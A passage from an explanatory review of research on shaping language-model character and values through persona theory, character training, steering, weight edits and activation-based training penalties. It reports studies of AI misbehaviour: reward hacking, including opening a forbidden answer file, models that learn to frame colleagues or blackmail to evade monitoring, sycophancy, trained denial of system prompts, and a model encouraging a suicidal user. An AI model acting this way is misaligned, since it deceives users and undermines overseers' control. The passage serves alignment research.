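Now suppose the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would supply it 90% of the time. The same answer no longer distinguishes between them, so the probability of the saboteur stays at 0.01.

This explains inoculation prompting, a remedy in which developers add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the bad behaviour acceptable. Models trained this way usually don't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare the method to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, however, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if they had the opposite meaning.

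The theory also predicts that training on statements about the Assistant should change its behaviour without any demonstrations, if the network can learn about the Assistant from documents. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, a network was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. It then responded in German when told to be Pangolin. The theory implies that training a model to falsely deny knowing its system prompt will make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. Training it to openly decline to disclose the prompt should avoid this. The Assistant's traits should also use the same representations as the traits of characters in stories. The toxic persona feature fits that prediction well, as does the assistant axis, a direction for assistant-like character that already exists in base models.

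Marks and colleagues also list behaviour that fits the theory badly. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few human characters who are good at mathematics would make. One Claude model denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and corrected itself in the next sentence. Strings of near-gibberish can make models comply with harmful requests, though they wouldn't persuade any plausible character. The researchers attribute these cases to the limits of the network, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a competent chemist. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any inhuman behaviour can count as a failed attempt at human behaviour.

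A coin-flip experiment raises a more serious difficulty. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete an unfinished message in which the user promised a harmless probability problem if a coin came up heads and a script for poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability across many variants. So post-training had changed how the model writes the user's text as well as the Assistant's. The Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own, and Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which.

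The difference between a network and the characters it simulates matters for editing. For example, a network might simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch from Alice to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The network would then deceive its users although neither character ever lies. A search for a representation of lying might find nothing, and making both characters more honest wouldn't help.

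### Writing a character into a model

If the Assistant is a character, developers can try to write it. Large AI companies already do this, but publish few details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) built a public version and applied it to three small open models. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a loving and a malicious one.

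In the first stage of training, a larger model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Preference optimisation then makes the model in training more likely to give the in-character answers. In the second stage, this model writes 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a long encyclopedia-style biography, and holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Supervised fine-tuning on these texts is meant to fill in details that the constitution left out.

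To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues gave the model two traits at a time, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to choose one to adopt without revealing which. A judging model read the answer and guessed the choice. From 25,000 answers, they ranked about 150 traits for each model. Training the three models for the same characters raised the average correlation between their rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, though nobody had listed them for removal. The new characters withstood attempts to make the models abandon them better than those produced by a system prompt or by steering.

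The method clearly changes a model's default manner, but it is less certain whether it changes what the model gives weight to. Asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama 3.1 8B all declined in their own style, much like the two models that refused to help defraud the pensioner. The trait test measures how an answer sounds, and the judge was the same model that supplied the in-character examples. Maiya and colleagues assessed the characters by their outputs, so the study doesn't identify an internal cause.

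### Side effects on traits nobody trained

Changing one trait tends to change others. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to instil 15 values, from empathy and honesty to deception and violence, in eight open models. They had a language model label the values in each response in existing preference data. For each target value, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it and trained the model to prefer that response. They also tried a system prompt telling the model to express the value, both alone and combined with the training.

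The figures below are the percentages of essays, poems and other texts on political topics that expressed the target value, averaged over the 15 values.

| Model | Neither | Prompt only | Training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 1.4 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 27.4 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 2.8 | 16.2 | 4.3 | 21.5 |
| OLMo 2, post-trained | 2.7 | 53.8 | 3.9 | 56.4 |
| Mistral, post-trained | 2.8 | 42.9 | 4.5 | 48.8 |

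In the post-trained models, training alone had very little effect, and most of the combined effect of training and prompting came from the prompt, so "induction" overstates what happened. The study defines a value as a trait that shows in text, so even a high figure would show only that a model expressed the value, not that it had a lasting disposition.

Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained and prompted for justice also expressed fairness. Less predictably, training and prompting for any of the 15 values, including violence and deception, made the models' language more empathetic and validating towards the user. Honesty, empathy and respect for the law increased refusals of harmful requests, while creativity reduced them more than violence or deception did. Arora and colleagues measured these effects with the prompt and the training together,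 so their results don't show how much of each effect would remain without the prompt.

A developer who adds concern for fraud victims should expect something similar. The model may become more flattering or refuse more often, and a test that covers only fraud would miss both changes.

### When documents fail to change what training teaches

Developers can also train a model on text about the desired character before post-training, in a stage called midtraining. The method usually relies on synthetic documents like those that Højmark and colleagues used to change a model's beliefs about its grader. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) used them to influence what a model would learn from later examples. Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs* that its documents linked unrelated traits, such as a taste for certain cheeses and pro-American values. When later training taught the model one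 trait, it also acquired the other. This result is promising for instilling values because no set of examples can cover every situation, and the documents could supply the reason behind the examples.

Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could also prevent a harmful generalization. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, totaling some 200 million tokens, that described reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. After training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on these documents, they used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing the tests on 103 programming problems. The tests were incorrect, but the model could pass them by exiting the program before they ran or by copying the expected outputs into its code.

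Before this second stage, the documents appeared to have worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, applied the idea to related questions and defended it in debate. It also judged its own hacks more favourably than the original model did. If the belief had been as deep as it looked, hacking should no longer have implied bad character, and the model should have stayed well behaved.

Reward-hacking models trained on the documents became more misaligned than those that had never seen them. The researchers averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague for a trading violation or use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Across separate training runs, models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the others scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompts used during reinforcement learning expressed the same idea as the documents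 in a sentence or two, and they kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to hack.

The same method worked with a second set of 19,000 documents, which said that reward hackers favour consequentialist reasoning, or judging actions by their results. The original model did not associate reward hacking with this kind of reasoning. After reinforcement learning taught the model trained on these documents to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents can create a new association but does not easily override one established in pretraining, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

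The experiment covered only one model and one set of programming tasks, and developers of commercial models may use far more text. The documents had also made the model somewhat more misaligned before it learned to hack, mainly on the blackmail test, so they may have strengthened the link they were meant to weaken. Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the usual tests. The model appeared to hold the new belief in direct questions, related tasks and hostile debate, but none of these results revealed what it would learn next. Probes might not have helped, because Slocum and colleagues had found that beliefs implanted by documents often have internal representations similar to those of real knowledge.

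*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) found that better control over the rewards can fail too. Researchers had a model write solutions under a system prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the honest ones without that prompt. The model then cheated more than before. The remaining solutions were correct, but the reasoning behind them still focused on ways to cheat, and training reinforced that reasoning along with the answers. Rewarding the billing model only for accurate reports of overcharging would have the same weakness.

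## Steering and editing the values of a finished model

Developers who train a model on new data choose the examples, but not which parts of the network change in response. Researchers who intervene on a finished model choose those parts themselves. They take a direction for the trait they want and either add it to the activations while the model runs or write it into the weights.

### The two forms of intervention

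The run-time form is ordinary steering, h′ = h + αv. The basic version adds the same αv at every token, whatever the text is about.

An edit changes the weights instead. Suppose a component multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. The simplest edit that writes a direction into this component is

W′ = W + λukᵀ,

where u is the direction to add, k is a pattern in the input and λ sets the strength. The component's output then changes by λ(k · x)u. Let u be the toy direction for concern for the victim, (1, 0, 0), and let λ be 0.5. For an input with k · x = 2, the output gains 0.5 × 2 × (1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0). For an input with k · x = 0, it doesn't change. The edit stays in the saved model and needs no extra software, although later training could still undo it.

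### Holding a model to its assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its default character. They had three open models answer the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, then averaged each model's activations for each role. The main dimension along which the roles differed ran from bards and ghosts at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and each model's default character was close to the consultants. The assistant axis is the default character's average activation minus the average over the roles, so it is another difference of means.

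The researchers used the axis to track models through long conversations in which another model played the user. The models stayed near the assistant end of the axis while they helped with code or edited text. They drifted away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one conversation, a distressed user told Llama 3.3 70B that they wanted to leave the world behind, and the model encouraged them.

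To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ under the activation's reading on the axis, a method they call activation capping:

h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If v = (1, 0, 0) and the floor τ is 2, the activation (1.2, 0.4, 1) has a projection of 1.2 onto v. That is 0.8 below the floor, so the formula raises the activation to (2, 0.4, 1). The activation (2.5, 0.4, 1) is already above the floor, so it doesn't change. For the real models, the researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-playing data, roughly the default assistant's typical value. They capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama.

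Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that cast the model as a character willing to do harm. Overall performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not decline. The researchers chose the layers and the floor using these same tests, so the benefit on fresh prompts may be smaller. When they replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama identified the danger and suggested contacting other people.

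Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers, and steering away made the models readier to take on other identities, which is good evidence that the axis is part of the cause. It is less certain that capping generalises. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. Capping leaves a language's ordinary activations unchanged if they lie above the English floor, but alters even normal answers if they lie below it. The intervention also works only while it is being applied.

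The axis measures how similar a character is to the assistant, not how good it is. It places an angel and a demon about equally far from the assistant, yet Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Capping can therefore stop a model from abandoning a character but can't improve the character. If the default assistant would merge the electricity company's billing records without mentioning the overcharged customers, the capped assistant presumably would too.

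### Steering along Schwartz's values

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, tried to steer values directly with a method called ConVA, which uses a direction in the model's activations for each of Schwartz's ten values. When they asked GPT-4o for passages with and without a value, the passages also differed in subject. Those about security, for example, often mentioned digital and financial matters, and a probe would have learned those subjects along with the value. So they had GPT-4o rewrite each passage to express the opposite value in the same situation and with similar sentences. A hundred such pairs per value were enough to train the probe.

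From these passages they trained a probe, P(h) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. The value direction v is w divided by its length. ConVA then adds the smallest push that brings the probe's probability up to a chosen level P₀:

ε = (log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − w · h − b) / (w · v).

Suppose w = (2, 0, 0) and b = −4, which puts the boundary at 2 on the toy scale. The activation (1.5, 0.4, 1) has a probability of about 0.27. Raising that to 0.9 requires ε = (2.2 − 3 + 4) / 2 = 1.6, which moves the first number to 3.1. Unlike ordinary steering, the method doesn't change an activation whose probability is already at least 0.9.

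Jin and colleagues tested the method on questions that set a value against something else, such as whether to keep traditional holidays at the expense of more personal celebrations. Three people judged that answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat put the target value first in 79% to 87% of cases with ConVA, 47% to 52% with a fixed difference of means, and 30% to 43% when a prompt told the model to play someone with that value. ConVA also worked when the prompt told the model to play someone who violates the value.

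Steering made the model much less capable until the researchers added a gate, a separate small network that turns steering on only when a prompt seems related to values. On four subjects from the MMLU knowledge test, the original model scored 0.476. Steering without the gate lowered the score to 0.272, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. With the gate, the model scored 0.455, mostly because the gate kept steering off.

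This is a sensible engineering solution, but it limits what we can conclude about values from the result. A lasting concern for people's interests should affect tasks that don't look like moral questions. The instructions for the overnight billing job mention only duplicate records, so the gate might well stay shut. Jin and colleagues even counted business ethics among the subjects unrelated to the ten values.

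The tests of generalisation were also fairly close to the training data, since GPT-4o wrote both the passages and the questions, and the model only had to give advice. As with Han and colleagues' value vectors, the internal cause is uncertain because the experiment only added directions. These directions may partly represent a value's vocabulary. When the researchers translated them into tokens, the achievement direction gave "perseverance" and the benevolence direction gave "volunteer". Security and self-direction, which Schwartz's theory treats as opposed, had similar directions in Llama, so strengthening one could strengthen the other.

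### Writing a direction into single components

ConVA's effect disappears when the steering stops. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering direction into permanent edits of attention heads and single neurons. For each component, they compute a difference of means v from the outputs of the block it belongs to. They then measure how far the component's average output points along v:

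g = cos(v, Wμ),

where μ is the component's average input. A positive g means that the component tends to promote the behaviour, and a negative g that it tends to oppose it. The strength of the edit is

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)),

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many weak contributors the method ignores. With ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.4, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1, one with g = −0.35 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets no edit. The output direction u is v scaled to length 1, and the input pattern k is Wᵀv scaled in the same way.

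With this choice of k, k · x is proportional to v · Wx, which is how much the component already writes along v for that input. The edit therefore scales an existing contribution up or down. If some heads in the billing model respond weakly to the customers' loss, such an edit could strengthen that response, but it could not create one if no component responds to the loss.

Sun and colleagues tested refusal under jailbreaks, a preference for true over false answers, and the length of a model's reasoning. At equal performance on unrelated tasks, their edits beat the best of three steering methods by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2% respectively. The edits for refusal and truthfulness mostly changed a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length changed neurons across many layers.

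None of these tests values in the sense that matters here. A model can refuse more often by matching requests to forbidden types, and one that prefers the true answer on a benchmark may still not report an inconvenient truth during a task. The edits do improve on steering because they persist without a run-time intervention, but the main experiments don't test whether they would survive another round of training.

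Guide Labs, an AI developer, says it built its model Steerling-8B with named concepts that people can adjust. If so, nobody has to search for a direction after training. But this is the developer's own claim, and a concept may not do what its name suggests.

### Prompting and fine-tuning as baselines

A run-time method should at least beat a written instruction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. The researchers gave each model ordinary instructions and used each method to try to bring the concept into the answers. A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0. The researchers also tested how well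 the methods detect a concept in text.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning small added matrices (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained to detect and steer (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting ranked first for steering and fine-tuning second. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a value accurately may be nearly useless for changing it.

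Bad labels caused some of the sparse autoencoders' poor result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features by matching their activity to the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering in Gemma-2-9B came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting. But they kept only the best matches between features and tags, and a developer who wants to change a particular value may not find a feature that matches it well.

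Steering may work better for values than for knowledge of specific subjects. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, while prompting the same kind of model scored 87.9. On imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. These results suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. That is encouraging for work on values, but the scores measure only how strongly a trait appears in text.

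Prompting doesn't change a model's values either, because its effect ends with the prompt. Its success mainly shows that a high expression score proves little, since a sentence of instructions can produce one. Fine-tuning is the more relevant comparison for lasting change, and in AxBench it beat every method that only steered activations.

### Uneven effects and lost ability

An average score can also hide cases where steering fails. Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same steering vector could have very different effects on different inputs. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of simple concepts and found that a difference of means worked best when the concept lined up with the network's final step, which turns activations into token probabilities, and failed when the concept was present in a more complicated form. This is a worry for values, because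 interrupting a job to protect someone takes many tokens and several decisions, unlike producing the single token "victim".

A probe's confidence on an input doesn't predict whether steering will work there. In a medical setting, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence in a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). About 88% of the signal that separated the two classes was shared with computation the model needed for the task, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. If a model's concern for victims overlaps in the same way with its understanding of what happened to them, removing or boosting that concern could impair the understanding too.

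*Mind the Performance Gap* measured the cost of steering sparse-autoencoder features in two Llama models.

This 2026 study found that accuracy on general-knowledge questions stayed within 5 to 10 points of normal when researchers steered the smaller model to be concise or diplomatic, which its answers already tended to be. Emotional and creative behaviours were rare without steering, and steering the model towards them reduced accuracy far more. Prompting for the same behaviours reduced it much less, so the losses seem to come from the steering itself. Accuracy therefore fell most when steering had to change the model's behaviour most, as it would for a developer who wants to instil a value that a model lacks.

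### Does finding the place help to change it?

Steer2Edit assumes that the components most involved in a behaviour are the best ones to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar assumption for facts, using causal tracing to measure where a network carries information. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model GPT-J assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measure how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

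For 652 facts, Hase and colleagues compared the recovery measured by tracing at each layer with how well an edit at that layer replaced the fact with a false one. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

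Part of the explanation may be that the edits' average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. The researchers also tried other versions of the task. In the version closest to tracing, tracing results were related to edit success, but a fixed early-to-middle layer was still a better choice than the layer tracing pointed to.

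Later studies extended the question from facts to behaviour, with mixed results. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reported that the best edit found at the supposed site of a behaviour did no better than the best edit found at a random site, which supports the warning that a successful edit is weak evidence of having found the cause. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), steering at selected places matched or beat steering throughout the network on every conversational trait compared, including hedging and apologising. This is an easier test than comparison with a random site, because intervening everywhere can do damage that intervening at one random site would avoid.

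*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared ordinary fine-tuning on corrections of an agent's mistakes with fine-tuning only the layers that seemed to cause them. In Qwen, the restricted method trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million. It left slightly more work for the overseer (0.225 compared with 0.205 on the study's measure) but did less harm to behaviour that was already acceptable. Results were mixed across five model families, and no simple rule predicted when the restriction would help.

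The nearest evidence for values comes from ConVA. Jin and colleagues steered the layers where their probes were accurate, except the last five. Those layers still carried the value, but steering them made the text less fluent. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found a similar gap in models that also process images and sound. Steering tended to work best in layers before those where probes read a concept most clearly. Neither result establishes that a value normally influences a choice in the layers ConVA steered.

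A stricter test would trace a choice, such as interrupting the billing job, to a site in the network, then compare edits there with equally strong edits at random sites, in both the original situation and new ones. An edit to a fact can succeed anywhere in the network if it changes the answer to one question and its paraphrases, but an edit to a value has to change choices that nobody listed in advance. If the edit bypasses the usual cause of those choices, it may change only the ones researchers used to find the edit.

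## Training a model with signals from its own representations

Several newer methods combine training on new data with the tools for editing a finished model. The training algorithm still adjusts the weights, but readings of the model's activations influence what the model learns from each example. Developers hope this will let a model learn only the useful lessons in a set of data. For example, it could learn arithmetic from answers written in a pirate's voice without learning to talk like a pirate.

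### Persona vectors and preventative steering

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns a trait's name and description into a direction in a model's activations. The pipeline generates prompts that make the model display the trait and others that make it do the opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets of responses. Most of the experiments concern evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information) in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

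Adding a persona vector while the model runs brings out the corresponding trait. The model's activation along the vector also rises before it starts a response that shows the trait, so this rise can serve as a warning. The vectors also worked on traits that came from training, so they can't represent only the obedience to prompts that Han and colleagues found.

The researchers showed this with datasets that give a model bad traits. After fine-tuning on wrong answers to math problems, for example, models gave evil, sycophantic and invented answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting the persona vector from the fine-tuned model largely reversed the change but also lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test.

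Preventative steering avoids most of this drawback. Researchers add the unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. Suppose the bad examples are most probable when the activation reads 3 on the trait, and the model's own reading is 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce a reading of 3. If the researchers add 2 throughout training, the reading is already 3, so training on the examples doesn't push the weights to raise it. When the researchers stop adding 2, the reading goes back to 1. Anthropic reports that this method kept the traits low with little or no loss on MMLU.

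*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a later post on the same project, gives figures for a more ordinary problem. Teaching a model new facts also makes it hallucinate more. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 events from after December 2023, each written as 20 different conversations. In both steering conditions below, the steering was just strong enough to return hallucination to its original level.

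| Condition | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Fine-tuning, then steering against hallucination | 37% |
| Preventative steering during fine-tuning | 79% |

Preventative steering cost 14 points of what the model would otherwise have learned, and steering afterwards cost 56.

The team also tried preventative steering on harmless data, including text the model had written itself. Sycophancy and hallucination dropped from their usual levels to about zero. The same arithmetic can explain the drop. If fitting the examples requires a reading of 1 and the researchers add 2, training has to bring the model's own reading down to −1, and it stays there when they stop adding 2. So the method can change a trait that the data alone wouldn't have affected. MMLU scores barely changed, but a multiple-choice test would not show whether the model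 had become needlessly disagreeable.

Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) provide the clearest check on this explanation in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*. They trained three Qwen3.5 base models on a mixture of deliberately sycophantic answers and ordinary instructions, while adding or subtracting a sparse-autoencoder feature for sycophancy. In the largest model, adding the feature at strength 5 lowered the later rate of sycophantic answers by 53.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, from about 86% to about 33%. Subtracting a modest amount raised the rate. Adding the same feature to a finished model also raised the rate, as the explanation predicts.

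However, the feature's meaning only partly explained the effect. At high strengths in the largest model, random features lowered sycophancy as much or more, and strong additions could make the answers worse. It was only at low strengths that reversing the sign made a clearly bigger difference for the sycophancy feature than for random ones.

These changes remain in the weights when the steering stops, but Wang, Zou and Wu don't claim that they survive another round of training. The result with the negative sign also suggests a way to instil a trait. A developer could subtract the model's representation of concern for victims while training on examples that show such concern, so that training has to build more of it into the weights. Nobody in these studies tried this with a trait they wanted the model to have.

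### Removing a concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a 2025 method from Casademunt and colleagues, withholds the unwanted concept instead of supplying it. Wang, Zou and Wu describe it as removing selected directions during training to shape how the model generalises. For an activation h and a unit direction v, the removal is

h′ = h − (h · v)v.

Fel and colleagues use the same deletion to measure how much a model relies on a concept, but here it applies throughout training. Later layers can't use the concept's signal, so the model has to learn to fit the examples in some other way. If either malice or a narrow coding habit could explain a set of insecure code examples, removing the direction for malice should lead the model to learn the habit.

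Ablation suits concepts that the task doesn't need. For example, a developer couldn't use it to stop the billing model from exploiting customers' losses if the model needed to represent those losses to merge the records correctly. Training may also rebuild the concept along another direction, as McGrath warned about pirate speech.

### Rewards read from activations

Reinforcement learning needs a score, and for many desirable traits no simple rule can provide one. Checking a long answer for invented facts, for instance, requires a person or a capable model with web search. In *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire trained probes to do this checking at a fraction of the cost and used their outputs as the reward.

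The experiment used Gemma-3-12B-IT and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to label each as supported or invented. One probe learned to locate checkable claims in Gemma's activations, and a second learned to estimate whether a claim was invented. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to maintain, retract or correct it, and two more probes graded the retractions and corrections. All four probes scored between 0.88 and 0.94 at separating good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance.

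During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new text. The model in training can therefore raise its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its activations alone.

The trained model was 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original, and its scores on standard benchmarks were unchanged. Grading a response with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as grading it with Gemini. The 58% reduction was measured with the probes still flagging claims and prompting the model to reconsider them, so it reflects both the change in the weights and this external monitoring. Goodfire says the model also hallucinates less without the probes' help.

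The reward is only partly internal, because the probes learned from Gemini's labels and so partly imitate an outside judge with less compute. If Gemini regularly mistakes obscure true claims for inventions, the probes may learn the same error, and training on the reward will push Gemma to retract those claims. The activations help mainly because they already contain information about factuality, so a very simple classifier can learn to separate true claims from invented ones using relatively few examples.

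### The loss in Mechanistic Shaping

Fel and colleagues put several of these methods into one framework, which they call Mechanistic Shaping. Its loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

loss = task risk + λ × violation.

The task risk measures how poorly the model performs its ordinary task. The violation measures how far the model breaks a rule about a concept, and λ sets how much the violation adds to the loss. Two models with the same task risk can therefore have different losses, and training favors the one with the smaller violation.

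For a rule about expression, a probe or a difference of means gives a reading z for the unwanted concept at each token of a response. The violation is the average over responses of

ρ(z₁) + γ ρ(z₂) + γ² ρ(z₃) + …,

where ρ turns each reading into a cost of zero or more and γ, which is at most 1, makes later tokens count less. Suppose three tokens have costs of 0, 2 and 4 and γ is 0.5. The total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. With λ = 0.5, a response that earned a task reward of 3 would end up with 2.

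Training can reduce this penalty by making the penalized responses less likely, or by changing the activations so that the same response gets a lower probe reading. Treating the reading as a constant when computing the weight updates prevents the second. Fel and colleagues tested training with and without this restriction, and the choice strongly affected whether the original probe still worked afterwards.

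For a rule about reliance, the violation is the average of ν², where ν measures how much the model's output depends on the concept. The simplest choice for ν is the slope of the output along the concept's direction. Another choice, Gradient × Input, multiplies that slope by the concept's current reading. Suppose the unwanted concept is agreement with the user, its direction is (1, 0, 0), the activation is (2.5, 0.4, 1) and the readout has weights (2, 0, 1). The slope is 2 and the reading is 2.5, so the violation is 2² = 4 with the slope alone and (2 × 2.5)² = 25 with Gradient × Input. The first violation falls only if the readout uses the concept less, while the second also falls if the model represents the concept less.

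In an experiment on images, a reliance penalty improved accuracy. The task was to tell land birds from water birds, and in the labelled training pictures every land bird appeared on land and every water bird on water. As with the coin agent, the labels fit either the bird or the background. An ordinarily trained network got 51.6% right in the hardest group of test pictures, while networks trained with a penalty on the background direction got between 93% and 97.7%.

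But Fel and colleagues found the background direction from pictures of 64 birds on both backgrounds, so someone still had to know what to vary. They tried to remove this requirement in a second task, detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Every training patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain, which is used to treat it. A language model examined what each sparse-autoencoder feature responded to and picked out those that seemed unrelated to the disease. Penalising reliance on those features raised accuracy in the worst group from 33.3% to about the level reached with balanced training data (56.0%), and sometimes higher. Each test group had only 25 patients, and the images used to compute the directions were balanced for drains, so the data already reflected some knowledge of the shortcut. The approach is still interesting for language models because nobody can list everything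 that coincides with kindness in their training data.

A rule can also depend on context. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise a spaniel by its tongue when the tongue is visible and by its ears otherwise. A useful value for an assistant would often depend on context too, since the assistant should defer to the user on many questions but not on whether to empty a pensioner's account. The three experiments on language models were simpler, each penalising a single unwanted concept.

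### Sycophancy with no visible source

The first of these experiments dealt with a side effect of preference training. Blank and colleagues had found that Olmo 3 became more sycophantic during direct preference optimisation. But when Fel and colleagues had a language model check the training pairs for sycophancy, it flagged under 1% of the responses, and more of the flagged ones were rejected than chosen.

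The likely source is the way the pairs were made. Most chosen responses came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and most rejected ones from a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B. Training on these pairs teaches the differences between the two models, and the large one is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. A bias too slight to notice in one pair could add up over some 125,000 pairs.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked a multiple-choice question, objected to the answer and recorded how often the model changed it. They computed a direction from replies in which the model gave in and replies in which it held firm. Steering the model along this direction could move the rate of changed answers from 0% to 90%, while a random direction lowered it only to 43%, so the direction affects the behaviour. They then ran preference training with a penalty on how much the model's preference for the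 chosen response depended on this direction.

With the Gradient × Input penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model made almost all the gains that preference training normally gives on six benchmarks, and its sycophancy stayed near its earlier level. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same direction also helped, but less. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated the probe had only a small effect. Data filtering, inoculation prompting and a penalty on individual responses all reduced sycophancy about as much as they reduced learning, a tradeoff that a lower learning rate would also have produced.

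The researchers suspect that the failed methods need the trait to be visible in particular examples, whereas their penalty changes the direction of the weight updates. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because several other reliance penalties also failed. They had better evidence for where the change occurred. They took five neighbouring layers of the shaped model, just below the layer where the penalty acted, and copied them into the ordinary model. This reproduced about three quarters of the reduction in sycophancy.

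This is the best case so far for training with internal signals, because the obvious alternatives did so little. It is weaker evidence that a value changed, because the penalty kept a trait from growing but didn't remove what was already there. The test also can't distinguish a model that gives weight to the truth from one that is stubborn, since both keep their first answer when a user objects. A better test would mix justified objections with unjustified ones.

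### The forbidden answer file

In the second experiment, the reward favoured bad behaviour. Qwen3.5-9B played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. It read the numbers from one file. A second file contained the target, but the instructions prohibited opening it. A correct solution earned 1 on the first attempt and slightly less on later attempts, so the model could get a higher reward by looking up the target.

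Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the forbidden file rose from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. The shaped runs subtracted an internal score from the reward:

new reward = reward − 0.4 × s,

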